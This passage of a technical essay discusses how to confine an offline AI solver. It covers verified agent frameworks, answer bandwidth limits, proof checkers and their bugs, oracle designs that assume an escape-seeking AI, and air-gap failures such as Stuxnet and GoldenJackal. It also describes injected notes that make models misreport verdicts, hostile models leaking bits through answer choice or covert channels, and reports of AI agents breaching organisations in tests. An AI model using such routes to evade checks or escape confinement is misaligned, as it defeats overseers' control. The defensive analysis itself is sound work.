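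Moon and Varshney offer stronger assurance with a mathematical proof about the software between an AI model and the outside world. They applied it to PocketFlow, a small framework for building AI agents. As far as they know, nobody had formally verified an agent framework in this way before.

They make no assumptions about the model's behavior. The framework defines a fixed set of actions, and the proof allows the model to choose any of them at every step. A first description of the system states which outside effects the policy allows. A second describes what the framework's code does. The proof then shows two things:

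- No sequence of actions can break the policy in the first description.
- Every step in the second description corresponds to an allowed step in the first.

Together, these mean that the framework never produces a forbidden effect, whatever the model chooses, so the guarantee holds equally for a weak model and a very capable one. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, checked the proof of this.

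For the factory's solver, the framework could offer two actions, "read the artifact" and "submit an answer". The policy might allow one answer per problem, with a fixed format and a size limit. A proof would then rule out a second answer or one over the size limit, even if the solver were a hostile language model. The proof could not show that the schedule in the answer was correct.

The proof assumes what Moon and Varshney call "effect exclusivity": the model can affect the outside world only through the framework's actions. If a bug in Python lets the model open a socket directly, the theorem still holds but no longer applies to the real system. Moon and Varshney say that the operating system, the sandbox and the hardware are outside the proof, and recommend using it with a sandbox. The Linux controls and the air gap are ways to enforce effect exclusivity.

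The operators also have to trust the policy, the link between the formal description and the real program, and Dafny itself. Moon and Varshney had language models write much of the formal description and proof, and used automatic tests to reject policies so weak that any program would satisfy them. The proof checker rejects faulty proofs, but a valid proof is useless if the policy is wrong, so a person still has to read the policy and decide whether it forbids the right things.

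The same method could in principle extend to lower layers. Mickens and colleagues want a formally verified hypervisor for Guillotine, and point to seL4, a small operating-system kernel, as evidence that this is possible. Linux is too large for anyone to have verified all of it. An offline solver needs so little from an operating system that a small verified kernel might be enough, although someone would first have to adapt the solver to run on it.

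## How does an answer come back, and can it be trusted?

The solver's answer has to reach someone who will act on it, so the setup always needs a route out. The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar point about the "leakproofing" problem, which Yampolskiy later tried to address. Chalmers imagined running an advanced AI in a simulated world from which nothing could escape. He concluded that a leakproof system is impossible, or at least pointless, because a useful system must affect people, and even observing it lets information out. He still thought the ideal was worth approaching with early systems.

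Noninterference fails for the same reason once anyone uses the answer. The operators can still limit how much the return path carries and have a program check each answer before a person relies on it.

In the factory, the solver could write one file containing the artifact's digest, a verdict and a certificate. At a set time, a fresh disc or a second diode would carry the file to a checking machine. That machine has no link to the live system and cannot send anything to the solver. Its checker would reject the file if the size, format or digest were wrong. Otherwise, it would test the certificate and show the result to an operator.

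### How much can an answer carry?

If a solver can choose among M different answers, its choice conveys at most log₂ M bits. The format of the answer therefore sets an upper limit:

| Return format | Upper limit | Limit for 300 jobs in two windows |
|---|---|---|
| "Solvable", "unsolvable" or "timed out" | log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| A value for each of n true-or-false variables | n bits | 300 bits |
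| A file of exactly B bytes | 8B bits | 8 million bits for a one-megabyte file |
| Free text of any length | No useful limit | No useful limit |

Certificates lower these limits. If a "solvable" verdict must come with a valid schedule and an "unsolvable" verdict with a valid proof, the solver can return only the true verdict or "timed out", a choice that carries at most one bit.

A 300-bit schedule can carry fewer than 300 bits of message, because most possible schedules break a rule. Suppose the rules about which jobs must go in different windows link all 300 jobs into one network. Choosing a window for one job then determines the window for every other job, so at most two schedules are valid. They differ only by swapping the two windows, and the choice between them carries one bit. If the jobs fall into c separate networks, the choice carries c bits. The checker can remove this freedom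 by requiring the lowest-numbered job in each network to go in the first window, so that only one schedule passes. Problems with more windows usually have many valid solutions and no such simple rule for choosing one.

### Checking the factory's answer

If a schedule exists, it serves as its own certificate. The checker doesn't need to know how the solver found it, because it can put the schedule's values into the formula and confirm that every clause holds.

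If no schedule exists, the solver has to supply a proof. *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) describes the usual method, reverse unit propagation, in detail. To show that a new clause follows from earlier ones, the checker assumes the new clause is false and goes through a list of earlier clauses. Whenever a clause has only one alternative left, that alternative must be true. If the checker reaches a clause with no alternatives left, the assumption was impossible and the new clause is proved.

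*Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) defines a proof format called LRAT, in which every step lists the clauses the checker should use, in order. The factory's formula has six clauses, numbered 1 to 6 from top to bottom. Its proof needs two more lines:

```
7 1 0 1 3 6 0
8 0 7 2 4 5 0
```

The first line adds clause 7, which contains only the number 1, meaning that variable 1 must be true and job 1 must go in the first window. After the zero, the line lists clauses 1, 3 and 6 as support. The second line adds clause 8, which is empty. An empty clause has no alternatives, so it can never hold, and deriving it proves that the formula has no solution.

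The checker works through the lines as follows:

| Line | Clause used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Assumption | Job 1 is in the second window |
| 7 | Clause 1: `1 2` | Job 2 must be in the first window |
| 7 | Clause 3: `1 3` | Job 3 must be in the first window |
| 7 | Clause 6: `-2 -3` | Contradiction, because jobs 2 and 3 cannot both be there |
| 8 | Clause 7: `1` | Job 1 is in the first window |
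| 8 | Clause 2: `-1 -2` | Job 2 must be in the second window |
| 8 | Clause 4: `-1 -3` | Job 3 must be in the second window |
| 8 | Clause 5: `2 3` | Contradiction, because one of them must be in the first |

If the solver had listed clause 5 instead of clause 6 on line 7, the checker would have found no contradiction and rejected the proof. The checker only looks up clauses and compares numbers. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) explains that a checker that does no searching can be small enough for people to verify mathematically.

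Proofs for harder problems are much longer. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (2026) describes a test in which a solver had to determine whether two 16-bit numbers can have the product 2³¹ − 1, which is prime. The solver produced a 2.8-megabyte proof in DRAT, a format that does not list the supporting clauses. A second program added them, producing an 11.8-megabyte proof in LRAT. The checker cake_lpr then validated the result in seconds. A machine-checked proof shows that cake_lpr is correct, down to the compiled program. Nobody has to trust the second program, because any mistake it makes causes the final check to fail.

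Even a tiny proof can carry more information than its verdict. The factory's proof could start by fixing any of three variables as true or false, and the supporting clauses on each of its two lines can come in four valid orders. That gives 6 × 4 × 4 = 96 valid proofs, so the choice of proof can convey about 6.6 bits. The checker should therefore pass on only the verdict. The operators can keep the proof on the checking machine in case they need to recheck it later with a better checker.

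### Bugs in solvers and checkers

Solvers make mistakes. According to *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026), early developers discovered bugs in their solvers well after deployment, because a report of "unsatisfiable" with no proof had hidden them. SAT solvers work on true-or-false formulas like the factory's, and the main track of their annual competition has required proofs since 2016.

SMT solvers, which also handle arithmetic, text and other kinds of data, are more complicated. *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2020) tested seven mature solvers on automatically altered formulas and found 29 previously unknown critical bugs. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) compared different solvers' answers to the same formulas. In one case, the widely used solver Z3 reported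 a solution to an unsolvable formula, while CVC4 correctly reported that there was none. The study found 489 bugs in the solvers' default modes, and many of the bugs it found across all modes produced wrong answers. These tests used formulas designed to expose faults, so they don't show how often a solver fails on ordinary problems.

Proof checking also lets people use a solver whose code nobody fully trusts. In *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025), language models rewrote parts of a solver. A simple program tested every reported solution against the original formula, and the established checker drat-trim tested every proof that a formula had no solution. The system would have discarded any solver version that failed a check, but all the reported answers passed.

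The software around a checker can fail too. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* describes a bug found during development, in which a program searched drat-trim's output for the word "VERIFIED". drat-trim prints "NOT VERIFIED" when it rejects a proof, so the program counted rejections as successes. cake_lpr exits with the code that normally means success even if the proof fails, so a program has to look for the exact line that reports a valid proof. The factory's operators should regularly give their checker a false proof and confirm that the whole return path rejects it.

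Richer proof languages need larger checkers, which leave more room for faults. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs, which are checked by a core program called the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. The fault was in a function for cutting up text, so Lean accepted a false theorem even though the kernel's logic was sound.

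The kernel has also had faults. The July release notes for Lean (2026) describe a bug that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have that bug, but one of the people involved showed that a single proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. In September, Lean's developers closed three more ways to get a false proof accepted, and nanoda had also accepted one of the false proofs. Using two checkers helps, but a proof written to exploit bugs in both may still pass.

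All three September faults required deliberately constructed input, and an OpenAI researcher found them with the company's internal models. A capable model might produce such input on purpose, though a conventional solver is unlikely to produce it by accident, and this is a reason to state the problem in the simplest format that can express it. For the factory's schedule, a verified LRAT checker is enough.

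### A solver that finishes before anyone checks

*A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication* (2026) describes a solver that can already work in a similar way. Ma, Zhang and Cázares built it for a competition in which each problem gives two equations about an operation on pairs of objects. The solver must decide whether every operation that satisfies the first equation also satisfies the second. An answer of "true" requires a Lean proof, and "false" requires an operation that satisfies only the first.

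In the competition's "Solo" mode, the solver can send a certificate to the judging program, get an error message back and try again. In "Marathon" mode, it receives a list of problems and cannot contact the judging program. It appends each complete answer to one output file and saves the file before starting the next problem. A separate program checks the answers after the solver has exited. If the solver stops early, its finished answers still count. The hosted environment has a read-only folder for the solver's program, no direct network access and only a small temporary work area.

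The judge accepted certificates for all 1,889 problems in the six public sets and for all 100 in a Marathon test. The developers could adjust the solver to these public problems, and they make no claim about its performance on the competition's hidden ones.

They also describe two bugs. In one, an early version kept useless equations such as s = s in its search and had not solved a problem after 810 seconds. After they fixed this, the proof took 0.6 seconds. The bug delayed a correct answer but could not have caused a wrong one to be accepted, because the judge checks every certificate independently.

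The other bug was in how the solver read its input. The problem files used an asterisk for the operation, but part of the solver expected a diamond, so it crashed before searching and got 0 of 800 problems accepted. With the symbol corrected, it got all 800. On an offline machine, the operators might not discover such a mistake until the output file came back, so they should test the exporter's format on a spare copy of the solver before sending a real problem.

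### The sentence that people read

A certificate supports a verdict about a formula, but someone still has to explain the verdict to the factory's planners. If a language model writes the explanation, it can report the opposite of a correct verdict. Huang and Deng (2026) studied this in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, using five open models of 8 to 20 billion parameters. Each model received a small formula and the solver's verified verdict, and had to report the conclusion.

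With neutral instructions, the models made four mistakes in 240 cases, and one model made all four. Huang and Deng then added false claims to the formula's text or to a note beside it, such as that the verdict came from an outdated version of the formula. With these claims added, the models reported the opposite conclusion in 61% of cases. One of the most successful attacks was a note that contained no command.

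Warning the models not to trust the formula and notes reduced the rate to 14%. Rewriting the false note to counter that warning raised it to 43%. In more than half of the original failures, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly and still drew the opposite conclusion. A program that checks only whether the verdict is correct would miss these failures.

The study used simple, prewritten attacks and did not test the leading commercial models, so its rates may not apply to those models. But the remedy does not depend on the model. Ordinary software can turn the verdict directly into a fixed sentence, such as "No schedule satisfies the rules in artifact 17." If there is a schedule, the software can look up the job names in the table that stayed in the quarantine store. A language model may add an explanation later, but nobody should treat that explanation as the answer.

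### If the solver is a trained model

The checker works the same way for a trained model, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on what produced it. But a trained model may have a reason for choosing one valid answer over another, or may look for faults in the checker. The model may also be useful for questions whose answers have no certificate, such as how long the factory's pump will last.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs for questions like this. It assumes the oracle has unlimited intelligence, wants to escape and has at least one possible output that would persuade or trick people into releasing it. It also assumes the oracle is perfectly confined except for its answers.

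Their low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of answers that people have judged safe. In the simplest version, the list is "yes" and "no". The design depends on the list really being safe, and on the oracle optimizing only for the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

The same problem can arise with several oracles. Suppose people are confident that any five-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five, but the two halves might combine into a dangerous ten-bit message. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if people can verify the first half, reward that oracle and shut it down before they run the second oracle. For the factory, then, a limit on each answer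 does not limit what a strategic solver can convey over many crossings.

The second design, the counterfactual oracle, can give answers of any length. Usually, the oracle shuts down with no reward before anyone reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, nobody reads the answer at all. An automated system waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If F is the true value and o is the oracle's answer, the reward could be:

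R = −I × (F − o)²

Here, I equals 1 if nobody reads the answer and 0 otherwise. The oracle can affect its reward only when nobody reads the answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. Its best answer is the value of F it would expect if nobody read the answer. This works only if the oracle cannot manipulate the automated system and the question is precise enough for that system to score.

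The design's main limitation appears when predictions influence events. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero only for predictions that nobody read.

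The factory's formula avoids this difficulty because whether three jobs fit into two windows does not depend on who reads the answer. A checker can also score the answer without waiting for later events. Developers who train a model as a solver could therefore let the checker set the model's entire reward and end the training episode before anyone reads the answer. The model would then gain no reward from influencing readers. This assumes that the model cannot deceive the checker and that it pursues the reward it was trained on, which developers cannot take for granted.

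### Valid answers can still do harm

A schedule can satisfy every clause and still be dangerous. It might put two jobs in different windows but leave a valve open between them, because nobody wrote a rule about the valve. The checker confirms only that the answer fits the formula, so it does not catch errors made in translating the problem into that formula.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that no program can detect in every case whether another program will do harm. The proof supposes that a program called Harm can always tell whether running a given program on a given input will harm people. For any program T and input I, one can build a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm only if T eventually stops, so Harm could determine whether any program stops on any input.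 Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for all programs and inputs, so Harm cannot exist.

The proof covers arbitrary programs and inputs, so it does not rule out a reliable judgement about a particular program or a restricted class of programs. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can formally verify restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling. They argue that this cannot help with a superintelligence, which would need the state of the world as its input to deal with problems such as epidemics. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) is also pessimistic about controlling advanced AI, but accepts that people can verify and fully control a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe.

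Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, also distinguish between arbitrary systems and ones built from parts with proven properties. For any model that is certain to stop, they propose a filter in which a "judge function" checks each output. If an output fails, the system returns an approved default instead. The solver's time limit, checker and "no answer" message work similarly. Melo and colleagues say that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge function. For the factory, checking clauses is easy, but nobody can write a clause for a danger they have not thought of. A person who knows the factory should therefore review a valid schedule before anyone uses it.

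### The cost of working in batches

Since an offline solver has no live channel for clarification, the operators have to send another artifact for every correction. When each artifact depends on the previous answer, k rounds take at least k transfer intervals. If artifacts leave every morning and answers return every evening, five rounds take five days, however fast the solver is.

The operators can save time by asking several questions at once. In the factory, they could send the original formula together with three variants, each leaving out one job. The answers would show in a single round that no schedule exists for all three jobs and that postponing any one of them is enough. The operators can also send one formula for each reading of an ambiguous rule, but ten rules with two readings each would need 1,024 formulas to cover every combination.

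Trying every combination of postponed jobs also becomes impractical. With 300 jobs, there are 300 ways to leave out one, 44,850 ways to leave out two and 4,455,100 ways to leave out three. A better method is to add a variable for each job that represents whether it is postponed, and then ask for a schedule that postpones at most one job, at most two, and so on. Ten formulas could cover every limit from one to ten. If the solver returns a proof that postponing six jobs is not enough and a valid schedule that postpones seven, the checker can confirm that seven is the minimum.

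Each extra question also gives the solver another answer to choose. Four verdicts can carry up to 6.3 bits without certificates, or four with them. A rejected certificate can also waste a full round, since the solver can't learn of the failure and try again as it could in Solo mode. The operators can reduce this risk by putting a copy of the checker on the solver's machine, so the solver can test its certificates before it finishes. The copy on the checking machine must still make the final decision, because a hostile solver could tamper with its own copy.

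## Where has air-gapping failed in practice?

Air gaps have failed mainly because people carry storage media across them. The security company ESET (2021) reviewed the 17 malware toolkits then known to target air-gapped networks, and all of them used USB drives. ESET found no confirmed attack that crossed a gap by sound, light, radio or heat. Forgotten links, software updates and staff who avoid slow procedures can also defeat an air gap. Government agencies warn about all three, but there are fewer published cases of them.

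### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, is a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, it was built to sabotage a particular industrial control system, probably in Iran. Such systems use programmable logic controllers, small computers that operate machinery. Engineers program the controllers from Windows computers that often have no connection to the internet or even to the site's internal network.

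The worm could reach those computers on removable drives. A flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files let it run automatically from a drive. It also hid in project files for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program the controllers, and ran when someone opened an infected project. An earlier version, which Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* describes, spread only through these project files. A rule against carrying programs across the gap would not have stopped that version, because the staff were carrying their own engineering data.

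Stuxnet had to cross the air gap in only one direction. It contacted its command-and-control servers when it could, but the worm already contained everything required for the sabotage. A data diode that allowed data to flow towards the controllers would therefore have let it through.

Symantec speculates that a contractor or insider may have brought Stuxnet in and that a drive may have carried it across the last air gap. The evidence about how it spread is firmer, because each copy kept a list of the computers it had infected. From 3,280 samples, Symantec traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Three of those ten came from one USB drive plugged into three computers.

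A rule that accepts only plain text in a fixed grammar, and rejects any other file before another program opens it, would have stopped Stuxnet. Write-once discs would not have been enough, since an infected computer could have recorded the worm on a disc. Scanning was not reliable either. Stuxnet was infecting computers by June 2009, but Symantec added a specific detection for it only in July 2010. Before that, its product had flagged the worm under the general label "Trojan Horse", but Symantec does not say when this began.

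Stuxnet also hid its changes to the controllers, so engineers looking for altered code would not have seen any. Malicious software on the solver's machine could likewise make every test there appear to pass, which is another reason to run the final check on a different computer.

### GoldenJackal

GoldenJackal is a group that spies on governments and diplomats. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes an attack on a South Asian embassy in Belarus that began in 2019 or earlier. The attack depended on a USB drive that went back and forth:

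1. An infected computer with internet access copied a malicious program to the drive and gave it the icon of a folder.
2. Someone plugged the drive into an air-gapped computer and clicked on the false folder. This installed a program that ESET calls GoldenDealer.
3. GoldenDealer saved information about the air-gapped computer on the drive, such as its user accounts and running programs.
4. When the drive returned to the connected computer, GoldenDealer sent this information to the attackers' server and received more programs for the air-gapped one.
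5. On the drive's next visit, the air-gapped computer ran the new programs without anyone clicking on them.

ESET inferred steps 1 and 2 of this sequence from a similar tool that the group used later, because it could not establish how the attackers first got in and did not recover the program that copied itself to the drive. It also never found the program that must have copied documents from the air-gapped computer to the drive. It did find a program on the connected computer that took files from drives and sent them to the attackers.

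Data crossed the gap in both directions. A rule that no medium may return from the air-gapped computer would have broken the cycle at step 4, and the attackers would have received no documents and no information about it. A single-use disc could still have brought in the original infection, so the embassy would also have needed a rule against running anything from the medium.

GoldenDealer checked for an internet connection every 15 minutes and would download programs directly if it found one. If a maintenance link opened for an hour each day, the software would check about four times while the link was open.

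Between May 2022 and March 2024, GoldenJackal used a newer set of tools against a government organisation in an EU country. ESET describes these tools as capable of reaching air-gapped systems, but says the component that spread programs by USB drive was not built specifically to reach them. This case is therefore weaker evidence that an air gap failed.

### What the 17 tool sets had in common

About half of the tool sets in ESET's 2021 review could only carry data out. The attackers using them had to decide in advance which files to steal, because they could not send new commands. The others could also carry commands in, although most accepted only a few simple ones. A rule against bringing media back out of the isolated system would therefore have stopped the theft in both groups.

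Most of the tools relied on an infected computer with an internet connection, as GoldenJackal's did. In a few cases, someone on site apparently prepared the drive and collected it afterwards. Rules about media are less useful against such a person, who may be someone the operators trust to follow them.

All of the tool sets attacked Windows, and over three quarters used malicious shortcut files or the Windows feature that starts programs automatically from a drive. A solver on Linux would have been safe from these tools, but an attacker could write new ones for Linux.

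The review may have missed some tool sets, as ESET acknowledges. Security companies discover much malicious software through reports from their customers' computers, and air-gapped computers send no reports. ESET knew of three of the 17 tool sets only from leaked documents. The review is therefore good evidence that attackers use USB drives, but weaker evidence that they use no other method.

In 2008, an infected USB drive plugged into a US military laptop spread malware to classified and unclassified systems, and the Pentagon spent nearly 14 months removing it.

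Official advice on portable media now covers most of the weaknesses that these tools exploited. *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, recommends that organisations buy their own media and treat any others as untrusted. It also recommends scanning media before and after use, write-protecting them when a computer only needs to read them, and reformatting them before using them on different equipment.

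New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB, says that agencies should not use rewriteable media for manual transfers between systems in different security domains. A looser Australian rule, which myctrl.tools' *ISM-0347* reproduces, allows rewriteable media if the receiving system can guarantee read-only access. That guarantee has to come from hardware, such as a disc drive that cannot record, because an administrator can undo a read-only mount.

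### Links missing from the diagram

Machines described as air-gapped sometimes have a network connection that people have forgotten or never knew about. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and seven partner agencies warn about this in *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which deals with computers that control physical equipment. A radio link inside such a network may not appear on any diagram, and a product may contain communication devices that its supplier did not document. The guidance does not describe particular incidents, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Operators can look for undeclared links with probes and continuous records.

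Suppliers often need access for maintenance. The NCSC recommends that they connect through a separate, monitored gateway, and that operators open the connection only when someone needs it. A power station may have no better option, but the operators of an offline solver can avoid remote access by replacing a faulty machine with a spare. They should also keep service laptops away from the solver, because Stuxnet searched for the computers that engineers used to program the controllers.

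Data can also leave through diagnostic logs. NIST mentions retrieving logs for off-site analysis as an ordinary use of portable media. With the solver, that would bypass the checker, and a log can hold far more information than a verdict. The operators should read logs on the solver's side and, if a supplier needs to see a fault, reproduce it on another machine that has never held a real artifact.

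AFP's "Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report" (August 2026) and Anadolu Agency's "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" (July 2026) report that AI agents broke into outside organisations during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. The agents reached their targets over the internet, so the test environments were not physically separate from it. These incidents are evidence about environments that were claimed to be isolated, and they don't show how well an air gap would have worked.

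### Each update is another crossing

An air-gapped machine receives no automatic updates, so someone has to carry each one across. This is riskier than carrying an artifact, because an update is a program and the exporter's fixed format cannot apply to it. But if operators don't update the machine, its known flaws remain. The NCSC calls this "self-established obsolescence". It says that obsolete products should not enforce security, and that current software counts as obsolete if it runs on an obsolete operating system. A new solver on an obsolete kernel would therefore count as obsolete too.

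Stuxnet exploited four flaws that had no patch when it appeared. Other malware was already using one of them, the shortcut flaw, in November 2008. Microsoft did not fix it until August 2010, so even a fully updated machine would have been vulnerable for more than 20 months. Stuxnet also exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2008, but this worked only on computers without the patch.

Digital signatures help show where an update came from, but attackers can steal the signing keys. In January 2010, Stuxnet's developers signed one of its components with a valid certificate belonging to Realtek, a chip company. Verisign, which issued the certificate, revoked it nearly six months later. An air-gapped machine cannot look up revocations, so operators should check for them on a connected computer just before carrying an update across.

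A simple model can help operators decide how often to update. Suppose they install n updates a year at regular intervals, and each has probability a of bringing in malicious software. Researchers publish f flaws a year at random times, and each flaw adds risk b for every year that it stays open. On average, a flaw waits half an interval for its fix, or 1/(2n) years. For small risks, the total risk per year is roughly:

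R = na + fb/(2n)

This is smallest when:

n = √(fb/(2a))

For illustration, let a be 1 in 1,000, f be 10 and b be 1 in 100. The best number is about seven updates a year. If the fixed format and lack of a network make each flaw 100 times less likely to cause harm, the best interval between updates grows to about 17 months.

Nobody knows these values accurately, and the model treats all flaws alike. Operators should update immediately to fix a flaw in the program that reads artifacts, because a malicious artifact could reach it on the next crossing. A flaw in a web browser doesn't matter if they have removed the browser.

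### Staff and slow procedures

If every correction to an artifact takes a day, a technician may be tempted to use a personal USB drive. In a company statement, ESET researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas warns that air gaps do not stop attackers from exploiting outdated systems or "poor employee habits". But the evidence that slow procedures cause breaches is mostly indirect, because published accounts of attacks rarely include people's motives. At the embassy in Belarus, someone clicked on a fake folder, but ESET does not say whether using the drive broke a rule.

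One response is to make shortcuts harder to take. NIST suggests authorising only particular people to use media for particular purposes, blocking unused ports (with epoxy if necessary) and setting up alerts when someone inserts a drive. GCSB (2025) requires agencies with classified systems to keep a strictly limited list of people who may approve transfers. A short list makes abuse less likely, but if everyone on it is away, nobody can approve a transfer.

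Good records help reveal shortcuts. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026) recommends logging who authorised each transfer, what moved, when, why, how, and where it came from or went. Someone must check at least part of the log every month, and all of it for secret systems. Any import that fails a security check stays in quarantine until someone reviews it. The June edition holds "users" accountable for the transfers they make, which the September edition, *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026), changes to "human users". The factory should likewise name a person responsible for every crossing, even if a program carries out most of the transfer.

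The operators can compare the exporter's manifest with a record of every medium the solver's machine has read. If the machine has read twelve discs and the manifest lists eleven, someone has probably bypassed the exporter.

They can also make the approved route faster, for example by keeping blank discs next to the exporter or adding a second daily release slot. With a second slot, the timing of releases could carry up to two bits a day instead of one, which is a small drawback.

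### Sound, light, radio and heat

Computers give off sound, light, radio waves and heat, and researchers have used all of these to send data between machines with no network link. Mordechai Guri and his team at Ben-Gurion University have demonstrated many such channels. In laboratory tests, the results have included:

| Channel | Highest rate in the test | Approximate distance |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 8 bits per hour | Up to 40 centimetres |
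| Sound | 20 bits per second | Up to 20 metres |
| Radio waves from memory chips | 1,000 bits per second | 3 metres, or 7 metres at lower speeds |
| Light from a hard-drive indicator | 4,000 bits per second | Needs a clear view of the light |

The slowest channel would take 52 hours to send the factory's 52-byte formula, but only seven and a half minutes to send one bit. If Schroeder de Witt is right that a single bit can do harm, a low data rate is not enough protection.

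All of these channels need a program on the isolated machine to produce the signal and another on a nearby device to decode it. An attacker normally has to get the sending program across the gap first, probably on storage media that someone carries in. A hostile trained model would already be on the isolated machine, but it would still need enough control of the hardware to send a signal. The live system could receive the signal if it controls a microphone or camera in the same room.

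ESET found no publicly confirmed attack in which malware used such a channel, although there have been unconfirmed reports. An older form of spying picks up accidental emissions from ordinary equipment and needs no software on the target. Governments protect sensitive equipment against it with shielding standards known as TEMPEST.

For most operators, the cheapest defence is to put the solver in its own room, keep phones, cameras and microphones out, remove the speakers and cover the indicator lights. A shielded enclosure also blocks radio waves, but ESET advises defenders to deal with USB drives first.

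### Which parts of the arrangement fail?

The same kind of failure can defeat one part of the solver arrangement and leave others working:

| Failure | What it defeats | What can still work |
|---|---|---|
| Infected import, as with Stuxnet | The solver's machine, if it accepts anything besides a validated artifact | The separate checker, and the ban on returning media |
| Returning drive, as with GoldenJackal | One-way transfer | The exporter's removal of names and context, which leaves less to steal |
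| Forgotten or maintenance link | The air gap | The restrictions on the solver's sockets, and the checker |
| Malicious update | The solver's machine and the restrictions on it | The checker, if it has not received the same update |
| Delayed update | Any control that relies on the flawed software | The air gap and the fixed format, which make the flaw harder to reach |
| Staff shortcut | The exporter, the approval and the manifest | The solver's restrictions, and the checker's test against the approved formula |
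| Sound, light, radio or heat | The limit on how much an answer can carry | The checker, and the removal of names and context |
| AI agents that attacked outside organisations | Software restrictions on a connected system | Unknown for an air gap, because there was none |

The checker keeps working in most of these cases because it tests the certificate against its own copy of the approved formula and doesn't rely on the solver's machine. It loses this advantage if both machines receive the same infected update or read the same USB drive. The operators should therefore update them separately, from different media, and run the false-proof test on the checker after each update.
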